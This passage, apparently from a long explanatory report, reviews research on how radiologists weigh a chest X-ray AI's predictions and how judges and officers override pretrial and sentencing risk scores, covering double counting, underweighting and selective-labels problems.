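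Gains in some cases and losses in others canceled out in the average. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the predicted probability of a finding was close to zero, but less accurate than they were without AI when it was in the middle range. The effect also varied with the radiologists' own unassisted estimates. The AI's prediction improved accuracy when they had been unsure and reduced it when they had been confident that nothing was there.

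A perfect reasoner would not, on average, become less accurate after seeing a mid-range score from the algorithm, so the losses in accuracy must come from how the radiologists used the score.

### An equation for the weights

The researchers described this with an equation that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. It works with odds. A probability of 75 percent is the same as odds of 3 to 1, and a new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by some factor. Evidence that turns up three times as often in patients with a disease as in patients without it multiplies them by three. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, which makes it possible to give each source a weight:

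log(final odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(radiologist's own odds)

The radiologist's own odds are those they would give without the AI, and they already reflect how common the disease is. The strength of the AI's evidence is the factor by which the AI's reading should multiply those odds. The weights *b* and *d* measure how heavily the radiologist counts the AI's evidence and their own odds, respectively. If both are 1, the radiologist gives both sources full weight. If *b* is smaller than *d*, the radiologist underweights the AI relative to their own reading.

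Double counting makes a radiologist overstate the strength of the AI's evidence. Suppose a radiologist and the AI have both responded to the same shadow on an X-ray. The AI's reading then adds little new information, so the factor the radiologist uses to update on it should be close to 1. A radiologist who double counts instead uses the factor that would be right for someone who had never seen the image. Agarwal and his coauthors call this error "signal dependence neglect," and economists call a closely related error correlation neglect.

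To estimate the weights, the researchers used 11,420 readings from the second and third versions of the experiment, which recorded each radiologist's assessment of the same X-ray with and without the AI. They trained a separate statistical model to predict the panel's verdict from both readings, and used it to estimate what a perfect reasoner would have concluded. Then they compared two versions of the equation in which radiologists allowed for the overlap with one in which they ignored it and so double counted. The double-counting version fit far better, scoring 3 on a measure where lower is better, while the others scored 29 and 32. In that version *b* was 0.26 and *d* was 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of the weight it would deserve if it were all new.

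The double counting is better established than the exact size of the underweighting. The estimates use the probabilities that radiologists reported, and people who express confidence poorly may report 95 percent when they are right only 80 percent of the time. When the researchers corrected the unassisted probabilities for this, *b* rose to 0.60 and *d* fell to 0.64. The radiologists still gave the AI less than full weight, but only slightly less than they gave themselves. Double counting remained the best of the three explanations, although all three fit worse than before. The method also assumes that a radiologist's reported probabilities capture everything that the radiologist and the AI both took from the image.

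### Two readings of the same image

Suppose the odds of disease are even before anyone looks at the X-ray. A radiologist reads the image and puts the odds at 3 to 1 in favor of disease, and the AI, reading the same image, does too. If both relied on exactly the same features, the AI's reading adds no new information.

| How the radiologist uses the AI's reading | Final odds | Probability of disease |
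|---|---|---|
| Allows for the full overlap | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Counts it as new evidence, at full weight | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Counts it as new evidence, at half weight | 5.2 to 1 | 84% |
| Counts it as new evidence, with the estimated weights (0.26 and 0.88) | 3.5 to 1 | 78% |

With the estimated weights, the two errors nearly cancel. A radiologist who wrongly treats the AI's reading as independent evidence, but gives it little weight, ends up close to the right answer. This happens only because the AI's evidence overlaps completely with the radiologist's. If the AI had relied on features that the radiologist hadn't noticed, the right answer would be 90 percent, and the same weighting would leave the radiologist 12 points short. Getting both cases right requires giving the AI more weight when it adds new information, which people who ignore overlap fail to do.

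A radiologist whose only error is to underweight the AI's evidence loses some of its benefit but decides no worse than without it. Suppose a radiologist orders follow-up whenever the probability of disease is above one third. This is roughly the cut-off implied by the median radiologist in the experiment, who treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding. The radiologist's own estimate is 20 percent, and the AI provides new evidence that should raise it to 45. If the radiologist gives that evidence a quarter of its proper weight, the estimate rises only to about 25 percent and the radiologist orders no follow-up. That is a mistake, but the radiologist would also have made it without the AI. If the evidence were strong enough to move the underweighted estimate past one third, the correct estimate would be higher still, so any change in the decision would be an improvement.

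The proof of this requires *d* to be exactly 1, and the estimate is slightly lower, at 0.88. If a radiologist loses some confidence in their own reading whenever they see a second reading, their estimated odds move closer to even, and this shift alone can occasionally take them across a cut-off.

Double counting can move a radiologist's estimate too far or in the wrong direction. The two findings in the experiment were present in about 15 percent of cases. Suppose a radiologist and the AI each put the chance of disease at 30 percent, again from the same features of the X-ray. The right answer is still 30 percent, which is below the cut-off for follow-up. But a radiologist who treats the AI's reading as independent will take it as further evidence of disease, because 30 percent is double the usual rate. With the estimated weights, the radiologist's probability rises to about 38 percent, and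 the patient gets an unnecessary follow-up. So even a radiologist who gives the AI only a quarter of its apparent weight can make a worse decision after seeing its reading.

When the AI's probability was between 20 and 60 percent, radiologists who saw it raised their own estimates on average, though a perfect reasoner would have lowered them. This fits double counting, in which radiologists treat the AI's reading as independent of their own. In 22.5 percent of readings, double counting would move the radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction, and in these the AI increased the average error by 0.042. In another 25 percent, double counting would move the estimate in the right direction without going too far, and there the AI reduced the average error by 0.095. The equation with double counting correctly predicts which group gains and which loses, while the versions without it predict gains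 in both. However, it predicts a much smaller gain than the radiologists made, so it leaves out part of what they do well.

Radiologists lowered their estimates when the AI's probability was near zero, and those were the cases where the AI helped most. This is evidence against another explanation that Agarwal and his coauthors considered for the unnecessary upward moves, that radiologists who worry about lawsuits raise their estimates in response to the AI but never lower them.

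### How much overlap is too much

The damage from double counting depends on how much of the AI's evidence the person already has. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each catch 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5 percent. If both do, the chance rises to 83 percent if they relied on separate evidence, but stays at 6.5 percent if they relied on the same evidence, because the second flag adds no information. A doctor who can't tell which situation applies could be wrong by more than 75 percentage points.

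Their model treats everything one could know about a case as a pool of small clues. The person has some of the clues, the AI has some, and the overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person trusts the AI fully but treats all its clues as new. The goal is to estimate a quantity, and the error is the average squared distance from the truth. If *p*, *h* and *a* are the strengths of the background knowledge, the person's clues and the AI's clues, and *T* is their sum, the error of the person with the AI is

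1/*T* + 2λ*a*/*T*²

The first part is the error if all the clues really were new, and the second is the error added by overlap. The person alone has an error of 1/(*p* + *h*), and the AI alone has an error of 1/(*p* + *a*). The table shows how these errors change as the AI improves, assuming that 70 percent of its clues are old and that the background knowledge and the person's clues each have a strength of 1.

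| Strength of the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person who double counts, with AI | Perfect reasoner with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.514 | 0.489 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.495 | 0.466 |
| 1.3 | 0.500 | 0.435 | 0.470 | 0.431 |

A weak AI makes the person worse. A somewhat stronger one, with a strength between 0.80 and about 1.06, produces synergy. Above that range, the person still gains from the AI but would do better to copy it. But even a weak AI helps if the person already has less than half of its clues. With these strengths, synergy becomes impossible once the overlap reaches 75 percent.

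Amin and his coauthors also argue that improving an AI does not necessarily reduce the overlap between its clues and the radiologist's. If developers give the AI more clues from the same pool, such as more X-rays of the same kind, the radiologist will already have about the same proportion of them as before. They conclude that as AI improves, it will eventually do better alone than with a person who keeps double counting. This follows from the assumptions of their theoretical model, including that people never learn to use the AI better.

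The assumption of full trust also doesn't fit the radiologists. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same six researchers, relaxes it. The paper finds that, for yes-or-no decisions, a weak AI harms someone who double counts and gives it a weight of β only if the overlap is greater than 1 − β/2. This threshold is again one half with full weight, but rises to 87 percent with the radiologists' weight of about 0.26. That may be why the radiologists, despite double counting, did no worse on average with the AI than without it. It also means that telling people to trust an AI more can backfire, because their distrust may be protecting them from the harm of counting the same evidence twice.

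Kong and colleagues tested the follow-up model on ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from one of two older language models, GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 points, though people gave the AI only a little over a quarter of the weight they should have. GPT-4o alone still did better than people using it. In a simulation, giving the AI the right weight added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. ChatBench therefore supports the finding that people underweight the AI, but it hardly tests the finding on double counting, because the people and the models shared too little evidence for the researchers to measure it well.

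### Which X-rays to leave to whom

If radiologists can't combine the AI's reading with their own well, a hospital might do better to keep the two separate. Agarwal and his coauthors calculated the best rule, set in advance, for delegating cases. Based on the AI's probability, the rule assigns each case to the AI alone, to a radiologist alone or to a radiologist who sees the AI's reading. It minimizes the cost of errors plus the cost of the radiologist's time, which they put at $10 per patient.

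For airspace opacity, the best rule assigns almost every case to the AI if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, the rule assigns more cases to radiologists, up to about 51 percent, and has them read most of these without the AI. When the AI's probability is close to zero, seeing it helps radiologists, but the AI alone does better. When the probability is in the middle range, radiologists do better than the AI, and they do best without seeing its number. An assisted radiologist is therefore the best choice in few cases. If radiologists reasoned perfectly, the rule would assign many more cases to radiologists working with the AI.

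The rule applies to one finding at a time, but radiologists have to check a real X-ray for many. A hospital saves little time by leaving the lungs to the AI if a radiologist still has to examine the same image for a broken rib. Radiologists might also read differently if they knew they were getting only the cases that were difficult for the AI.

CheXpert dates from 2019, and newer image models may be considerably better. The share of radiologists it beat and the share of cases it should handle alone apply only to that model. A model that gave fewer intermediate probabilities would also do less of the harm found in the experiment. The evidence on how people weigh a second reading depends less on the model, since a better one would still use the same image as the radiologist.

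Studies of other tools have had mixed results. *Deep Learning Algorithms Versus Radiologists in Digital Breast Tomosynthesis*, a meta-analysis of three-dimensional breast imaging, found that neither junior nor senior radiologists improved significantly with an AI's help. But Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, cite a meta-analysis in which AI cut reading time by 27 percent and raised sensitivity by 12 percent.

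### Which radiologists gain

About 48 percent of the radiologists in the experiment became more accurate with the AI. In *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024) studied 140 of them across 15 findings to see what predicted who would benefit. Neither years of experience, specializing in chest imaging, nor previous use of AI tools predicted it.

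Weaker radiologists did not reliably gain more from the AI than stronger ones, although a careless analysis would have suggested that they did. A radiologist who happens to do badly on a set of X-rays without the AI will probably do better on the next reading, with or without help. If researchers use the same X-rays to measure both skill and improvement, this improvement looks like a benefit of the AI. When Yu and colleagues measured the two on separate patients, the apparent advantage of weaker radiologists was no longer significant. The AI's accuracy did matter, because its errors made radiologists less accurate overall and on half of the individual findings.

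Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalyzed all 227 radiologists and accounted for their calibration, meaning how well each one's confidence matched their accuracy. Less accurate radiologists gained more from the AI than equally calibrated colleagues, and better-calibrated radiologists gained more than equally accurate colleagues. The calibration result makes sense because radiologists need to know how good their own judgment is to decide when to defer to a second opinion. However, the differences are around half a percentage point, and neither is significant among the 140 radiologists who most resemble Yu's sample. With a finer measure of calibration, less accurate radiologists still gained significantly more, but better-calibrated ones did not.

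### Distrust, overconfidence and experience

Psychologists have often explained underweighting as a dislike of algorithms. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, had people choose whether to stake a bonus on an algorithm's forecasts or a person's. Those who had watched the algorithm make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to choose it, even when they had also seen it outperform the person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found a seemingly opposite effect. People gave the same advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from another person.

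The two results are compatible because the people in Logg's experiments mostly hadn't seen the algorithm fail. Their preference for it also weakened when the alternative was their own judgment, and professional forecasters gave its advice less weight than laypeople did. Radiologists are experts comparing an algorithm with their own judgment, so both lines of research would lead us to expect them to underweight its advice.

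Later work suggests that dislike is often the wrong explanation. Few of the radiologists thought poorly of the AI, and they did move their assessments toward its. In an interview, *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Moehring described another experiment in which fact-checkers sometimes overrode an AI that gave a statement a 95 percent chance of being true. They did so mainly out of overconfidence, acting as if their own information was much better than it was. The radiologists judged their own evidence about right but gave too little weight to the AI's. Feedback on their own accuracy might therefore help the fact-checkers but would do less for the radiologists. To address double counting, Moehring suggests training AI tools to concentrate on what people tend to miss.

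People's responses to an algorithm may also change with experience, which an experiment lasting a few sessions can't show. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues followed 389 radiologists at a large American health system as it introduced a tool that flags possible blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30 percent of the tool's flags in the first year and 12 percent by the second, although some individuals still rejected about half. This decline suggests that seeing an algorithm make mistakes doesn't always make people less willing to rely on it.

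The radiologists may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. It is impossible to tell which from the records, because they show whether the radiologist and the tool agreed but not whether the patient had a clot. Death rates stayed about the same after the tool arrived, but they are too crude to reveal a modest change in radiologists' accuracy. Follow-up scans cover only the 3.8 percent of patients who came back within 30 days, and if a scan shows no clot, the clot may have been treated successfully or may never have existed.

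## What happens when judges override a risk score

Courts have trouble telling which overrides were mistakes, as did the health system that recorded the flags its radiologists rejected. A court can observe whether a defendant would reoffend or miss a hearing on release only if the judge releases them, a problem called selective labels. A running count like Meehl's would therefore include outcomes for lenient overrides, where the judge releases someone despite a high risk score, but not for harsh ones, where the judge jails someone despite a low score.

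Judges may also override a score without disagreeing about risk. A judge who jails more people than the score recommends may rank defendants just as the score does but want a stricter cut-off. The misconduct rate among released defendants (the share who miss court or are arrested for a new crime before trial) doesn't show whether a judge is better at assessing risk or just stricter. A strict judge releases only people who look safe, and so tends to have a low misconduct rate even with mediocre judgment.

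### The same number of releases

Researchers can manage both difficulties by comparing a judge and a score that release the same share of defendants. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues did this in a 2018 study of bail in New York City. They began with defendants whom lenient judges had released, so that the outcomes were known. They then used a trained model to select additional people from this group to jail, until the release rate fell to that of a stricter judge. In their policy simulation, ranking defendants by the model's predictions could cut crime by up to about 25 percent with no change in the number jailed, or cut the jail population by about 42 percent with no increase in crime. The judges had not seen the model's predictions, so the study shows how much a model could add but doesn't show what judges do when they have one.

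In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2025) studied judges who were shown risk scores. For each judge, they estimated how much misconduct would have occurred if the court had released the same number of people strictly in order of their scores. Suppose three judges each handle 1,000 similar defendants, and the score's cut-off would release 800 of each judge's defendants.

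| | Released | Misconduct among those the judge released | Misconduct if the score chose the same number | Effect of the judge's choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 800 | 128 (16%) | 104 (13%) | 3 points worse |
| Judge B | 900 | 126 (14%) | 126 (14%) | none |
| Judge C | 800 | 88 (11%) | 104 (13%) | 2 points better |

Judge A releases as many people as the score recommends but chooses different people, and more of them get into trouble. Judge B releases 100 people against the recommendation but chooses those with the next-lowest scores. These overrides come from leniency alone, and the comparison does not count them as errors. Like Judge A, Judge C departs from the score's ranking, but does better than the score.

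The judges' own figures come straight from court records. The score's figures have to be estimated, because some of the 800 lowest-scoring defendants went to jail when Judge A handled their cases, so the records can't show how they would have behaved if released. The researchers based the estimate on other judges' cases. Judges in this court work rotating shifts, so among people arrested at about the same time and place, the assignment of judges is close to random. If a judge releases nearly everyone below the cut-off, those defendants' outcomes therefore show how the whole group would behave.

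If no judge is that lenient, researchers can estimate the misconduct rate from the trend across judges. Say one judge releases 80 percent of the low-scoring group, and 12 percent of those released commit misconduct. Another releases 90 percent, and 12.5 percent of those released commit misconduct. A straight line through these two points reaches 13 percent when everyone is released, and 13 percent of 800 is the 104 in the table. Angelova and her coauthors drew such lines through the results of 62 judges and repeated this for a range of cut-offs that covered the judges' actual release rates.

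Without the near-random assignment, researchers could say only that each jailed defendant might or might not have misbehaved if released, and the share of judges who did worse than the score could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent.

### Sixty-two judges in one city

The study covers 37,855 bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Judges received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. Only a 6 on the new-arrest score led to a recommendation to detain, which happened in about 16 percent of cases. Judges overrode 54 percent of the recommendations to detain and 12 percent of the recommendations to release. They still paid attention to the score, since release rates fell by nearly 14 percentage points where the recommendation switched from release to detention.

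At the judges' own release rates, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Releasing the same number of people in order of their scores would have prevented about 300 offenses a year. The researchers estimate that 90 percent of the judges did worse than the score and 10 percent did better. They also estimate that 69 percent did worse than a lottery that released the same number of people. Both the journal article and the 2023 working paper report the 90 and 10 percent figures, and the more detailed results come from the working paper.

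The comparison with a lottery needs some caution. The researchers estimate that a lottery would produce a misconduct rate of 14.7 percent, however many people it released. The rate among the people the judges actually released was 15.9 percent. Together these figures imply that the 17 percent of defendants who stayed in jail would have had a misconduct rate of only about 9 percent if released, so the judges jailed safer people, on average, than they released. Money bail could have this effect, because it keeps people who can't pay in jail whether or not they are dangerous.

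But the 9 percent depends heavily on how the researchers extend the trend across judges. When they used a more flexible curve, the estimated rate for all defendants fell to 13.5 percent. That would mean the jailed defendants had a misconduct risk of about 2 percent, which is hard to believe because their scores were higher on average. The 69 percent also has a standard error of 14 points, so the true share could plausibly be below half or close to all.

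The comparison with the score is more secure. In one check, the researchers extended each trend only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for the best and worst possible outcomes among the remaining defendants. At least 87 percent of judges still did worse than the score. The share was 91 percent when the researchers weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society, so it is unlikely that the judges were ignoring missed court dates to concentrate on serious crime. It rose to 95 percent when the researchers compared judges with a more sophisticated machine-learning model instead of the court's point system.

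The study included no judges who worked without the score, so it can show that most judges did worse than the score alone, but not whether seeing the score improved their decisions.

### What the better judges did differently

Some differences between judges persisted. A judge who did one point worse than expected from the score in the first half of the period did about 0.7 points worse in the second half. Years of experience, political affiliation and a law degree did not predict who did well. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges, the only significant difference in background.

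To find out what the better judges were doing, Angelova and colleagues split the 62 judges into two groups. They put a judge in the weaker group if, based on the data, there was at least a 90 percent probability that the judge did worse than the score. Everyone else went into the stronger group, including some judges who probably did not beat the score. On average, the stronger group still had 1.5 points less misconduct than the score, while the weaker group had 3.5 points more.

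The stronger and weaker judges overrode the score about equally often, for defendants with similar scores and criminal records, but they differed in how they used private information. Using a version of the bootstrapping that Dawes described, the researchers trained a model to predict each group's releases from the facts that the score also used, then estimated how well each model would have done in the judges' place. The two models did about equally well, and both did slightly worse than the score. The weaker judges did worse than their model, as one would expect from bootstrapping studies. The stronger judges did better than theirs, so whatever they added to their usual policy must have been useful.

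Both groups had the same kind of report, which listed many facts that the score left out. The weaker judges were more likely than the stronger ones to jail people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, though neither fact predicted misconduct particularly well. They were also more likely to release people charged with violence against an adult, or people for whom a pretrial officer had noted an aggravating factor such as a threat to the community, even though these facts did predict misconduct. This extra information helps only judges who know which parts of it matter, and many of these judges seem to have gotten this wrong.

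The weaker judges also reacted more to recent events. Occasionally a judge hears the case of someone arrested for murder or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. The judge usually had no part in that release, and the case provides almost no information about the next defendant. Yet judges' release rates were 5.4 percentage points lower over the next four shifts, returning to normal by the fourth. The drop was 5.6 points among the weaker judges, while the stronger judges showed no significant change. It occurred mostly among defendants whose risk scores supported release, and was 10 points for non-white defendants but under 1 point for white defendants. Misconduct among those released barely changed, so judges were not singling out the more dangerous defendants when they became stricter.

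In a survey of 28 of the judges, the stronger ones reported giving less weight than the weaker ones to demographics, mainly race, and more to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford to pay. The judges' decisions were consistent with these answers. Weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set money bail for defendants with the same score, and stronger judges more often required drug treatment or supervision by a pretrial officer.

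That last difference makes the result harder to interpret, because the comparison treats low misconduct among released defendants as a sign that the judge predicted well. If treatment or supervision prevents some misconduct, a judge who orders more of it will see lower misconduct rates without being any better at predicting which defendants are risky. The stronger judges may have done better partly because they predicted risk more accurately and partly because they chose better ways to respond to it.

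### A trial in which the score did worse

A randomized trial of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Dane County, Wisconsin, had a very different result. Dozens of American jurisdictions use the PSA, which uses a defendant's age and criminal history to rate the risks of missing court, a new arrest and a new violent offense. A local formula turns these ratings into a recommendation of either cash bail or a "signature bond," which lets the defendant go without paying.

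*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 1,891 first arrests from the trial. The same judge decided every case, with the PSA's recommendation in a random half and without it in the rest. The main analysis uses arrest for a new crime as its outcome, and a quarter of the defendants had such an arrest. A decision counts as an error if the judge released someone on a signature bond who was then arrested for a new crime, or required cash bail from someone who would not have been arrested for one if released on a signature bond.

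The court can't observe needless cash bail directly, but the random split lets researchers compare how often it happened in the two halves. Because the halves are alike, they should contain the same share of people who would stay out of trouble on a signature bond. If fewer of these people got signature bonds in one half, more of them must have gotten needless cash bail there. Researchers can therefore calculate the difference between the halves without knowing the total in either.

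When the judge could see the recommendation, the judge's decisions matched it 5.6 percentage points more often. But the judge made about as many errors of each kind with the score as without it, so there was no sign that the score improved the decisions.

Testing the score alone was harder because no defendant's bail depended only on the PSA. The judge disagreed with it in slightly more than 30 percent of cases, usually because the PSA was harsher. To see why this helps, suppose a judge and a score disagree about 30 people.

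- For 20 of them, the judge gave a signature bond and the score recommended cash bail. The court knows what happened next: 15 stayed out of trouble and 5 were arrested. Following the score would have meant 15 needless bail decisions and 5 fewer releases that ended in an arrest.
- For the other 10, the judge required cash bail and the score recommended a signature bond. Nobody knows how these people would have behaved. At one extreme, all 10 would have stayed out of trouble and the judge's cash bail was needless every time. At the other, all 10 would have been arrested.

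Following the score would lead to 5 to 15 more needless bail decisions than the judge makes. In the case most favorable to the score, it would add 15 and avoid 10. It could lead to anywhere from 5 fewer to 5 more errors of the other kind.

In Dane County, following the PSA alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judge imposed, while the difference in releases followed by an arrest was generally not statistically significant. Whether the judge did better overall therefore depends on how bad each error is. Ben-Michael and his coauthors found that the judge was clearly better if one needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that ends in a new arrest. Below that ratio, the trial doesn't show which was better. The PSA was not clearly better at any ratio from 0.01 to 100.

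So the trial gives no clear answer if the two errors count equally, or if, as in the earlier example, a false negative is three times as bad as a false positive. It is fair to say that the score did worse than the judge on needless bail, but saying that it did worse on errors overall goes slightly beyond the evidence.

The researchers also used Llama 3, an open language model, to recommend bail from the same facts that the PSA uses. Its recommendations were also harsher than the judge's decisions and would have led to more needless cash bail. The researchers then looked for a rule about when to show the judge the PSA. The best rule was to show it only for people with high scores for both missing court and new arrests, plus a warning for violence. This would have reduced the error rate by about one percentage point.

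These figures come from interim data covering about 40 percent of the trial's cases. Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) report on the full trial in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. They also found that the score changed decisions but not outcomes. Among defendants rated 5 out of 6 for new crime, judges gave signature bonds to 45 percent when the score was available and 58 percent when it was not. Across all defendants, however, 28 percent of the group with scores and 27 percent of the group without were arrested for a new crime, and the two groups spent about the same number of days in jail.

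Griffin and colleagues offer two likely reasons. First, people with high PSA scores missed court only slightly more often than people with low scores, so the score gave officials little useful information. Second, the kind of bail hardly affected defendants' behavior, so better predictions couldn't improve outcomes much. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on one kind of bail and not on another.

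### Why the two courts got different answers

The two studies tested scores differently. In Dane County, the researchers tested the recommendation officials received, with the cut-off the county had chosen. Angelova and her coauthors moved the cut-off until the score released as many people as the judge did. If a county sets its cut-off too low, the first method counts every resulting needless bail against the score, while the second removes the problem before comparing the two. The score in Dane County might have done worse mainly because of its cut-off. Greiner thought so, and Harvard's *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports him saying that the algorithm overpredicted misbehavior and seemed to be set too harsh, which the county could correct by recalibrating it.

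Recalibration would not fix a score that ranks people badly, though, and Griffin's results suggest that the PSA did so in Dane County. The PSA uses the same scoring everywhere, and only the formula that turns scores into recommendations is local. The mid-Atlantic city had built its score from its own court records and updated it several times. Judges there were therefore compared with a better score, which did almost as well as a machine-learning model. The model would have lowered misconduct by only another 0.4 points.

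The judges also had less information than the officials in Dane County. They generally decided from the written report before the hearing, which took place by video, usually lasted under five minutes, and almost never included the prosecutor. Dane County officials decided at a hearing where both the prosecutor and the defense lawyer could have the score. A judge who hears from both sides may learn more that the score leaves out, but neither study tested whether this mattered.

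The analysis by Ben-Michael and colleagues also covers a single judge over 30 months, according to Harvard. If one judge in ten can beat a good score, and more can beat a weak one, finding one who does is not surprising. The Dane County result is therefore compatible with most judges doing worse than a well-calibrated score. But it does show that a court can't assume its score is better than its judge.

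The trial may also understate the PSA's effect on a judge who uses it every day. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions* (2025) criticizes the common assumption that each judge has a fixed tendency to follow or ignore recommendations. The judge in Dane County saw the score in about half of the cases, and may have relied on it less than if it had always been available. The judge may also have learned from the score which facts to look for in the remaining cases, which would make decisions in the two halves more alike.

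In a sister trial in Utah, judges were often harsher than the PSA. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) covers four counties where judges made the first bail decision from paper files, without a hearing. In 53 percent of all cases decided without the score, the judge required cash bail although the PSA recommended release without it. With the score, this fell to 46 percent. In only about 5 percent of cases did the judge release someone without cash bail when the PSA recommended requiring it.

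The Utah judges may have had some reason for their harsh overrides. When the PSA recommended release and the judge had not seen the recommendation, 14 percent of the people given cash bail were arrested again within two years, compared with about 10 percent of those released without it. But these raw rates can't show whether the bail was necessary. People can't be rearrested while they are in jail, so the 14 percent may understate the risk of releasing them, and having to pay bail may change how people behave.

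More direct evidence suggests that many harsh overrides do little to improve safety. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment Instruments More Often?* (Anwar, Engberg and colleagues, 2024) compared judges by how often they followed recommendations to release. About 15 percent of judges followed them less than 40 percent of the time, and 22 percent followed them more than 70 percent of the time. The second group released more than three times as many defendants, but defendants assigned to the two groups reoffended at the same rate.

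Anwar and her coauthors found that judges often depart from the score because they penalize criminal history and serious charges more heavily than it does. This looks like the double counting found among radiologists, since a typical pretrial score already includes criminal history. Some judges might instead think the score underweights these facts, but if they were right, their extra strictness should have prevented some crimes.

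### Overrides by lay people and supervising officers

In an experiment published in 2019, Ben Green and Yiling Chen showed online workers short written profiles of defendants and asked how likely each defendant was to miss court or be arrested again. Some participants also saw a risk score. They predicted less accurately than the score, and they could not tell how accurate either they or the score had been. Seeing the score also led them to raise their predictions for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants. Apart from the score, participants had only the written profiles to go on, so they had little chance of beating it. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about experienced judges than about what people do when they have no good reason to override.

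Professionals who assess people convicted of sexual offenses have information beyond the risk score, from interviews and treatment records. In a 2009 meta-analysis of 118 groups of such people, R. Karl Hanson and Kelly Morton-Bourgon found that formulas predicted new offenses better than unstructured professional judgment did. In a few of the studies, evaluators could also adjust a formula's result for anything else they thought important, and the adjusted ratings predicted less well than the original ones. The evaluators apparently made exceptions like the one in Meehl's broken leg example when the facts didn't justify them.

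Officers who supervise people after a conviction can also override risk scores. In a 2016 study of federal probation and supervised release in the United States, Thomas Cohen and colleagues found that nearly all overrides moved people to a higher risk level. Many of these people had committed sexual offenses. The people moved up reoffended at rates closer to those of their original level than to those of the level the officers chose.

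Selective labels are less of a problem here than in bail, because everyone under supervision lives in the community, where researchers can observe whether they reoffend. But raising someone's risk level usually brings closer supervision. This may prevent some crimes, making a correct override look like a mistake, or help officers discover crimes they would otherwise have missed, making a mistaken override look correct.

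### When the judge wants something else

Judges can pursue several goals when sentencing someone after a conviction, whereas the mid-Atlantic city's law gave them only one in bail decisions, which was to release most people while keeping misconduct low. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarizes Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac's study of how Virginia judges used risk scores in felony sentencing after the state introduced them. Judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores, but they were lenient toward young defendants even when the scores were high. They also used the scores less over time. The scores did not bring the gains in public safety that their designers had expected.

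Young people are more likely to reoffend, so a score that predicts reoffending rates them as high risk, which favors a longer sentence. But many judges also think that a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old for the same act, or has more to lose from a long sentence. A judge who gives the 19-year-old a shorter sentence despite the score may fully agree with its prediction. Researchers who measured only reoffending would count this as a bad override, even though the judge achieved a goal they did not measure.

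Stevenson and Doleac also estimated what would have happened if the judges had strictly followed the recommendations. According to *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026), fewer people would have gone to prison, but reoffending would have risen slightly and young defendants' sentences would have become longer relative to other people's. A more accurate score would not settle whether the judges were right to imprison more people overall while treating young defendants more leniently, because that is a question about punishment.

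Competing goals can't easily explain the results from the mid-Atlantic city. Angelova and colleagues considered whether the weaker judges were giving up some accuracy for racial fairness, and found that judges who did better than the score on accuracy also tended to do better on fairness. They also repeated the comparison within groups defined by defendants' race, age, education and charge. In every subgroup, at least 74 percent of judges did worse than the score. If judges had knowingly taken more risks for young defendants, for example, the shortfall should have largely disappeared when the researchers compared young defendants only with one another.

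A score can also change how much a person cares about risk. Green and Chen tested this in 2021 with 2,140 lay people. Some decided whether to release defendants, and others decided whether to approve government loans. Participants who saw a score gave more weight to risk, which counteracted the benefit of their more accurate predictions. This change increased the racial gap in detention by 1.9 percent in the bail task and reduced the amount of aid by 8.3 percent in the loan task. A court that introduces a score to improve predictions may therefore also shift the balance between safety and liberty without deciding to.

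Judges also have to consider their own authority and the blame they could face. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) examines how criminal court judges' concerns about legitimacy affect their use of pretrial scores, since relying on a score that misrepresents a defendant's risk can undermine a judge's authority. Albright (2025) found that lenient recommendations increased lenient bail decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases, as one would expect if a recommendation protects judges from blame when a release goes wrong.

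Elections can also lead judges to override a score less often. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* reports that bail judges who faced reelection became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct by defendants changed little, and soon after the election the judges went back to releasing defendants as they had before. A release that ends in a serious crime is more damaging to a judge in the weeks before a vote, and a judge who follows a recommendation to detain avoids that risk. It is unlikely that the judges briefly thought the score was more accurate.

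## How child-protection workers use facts the score lacks

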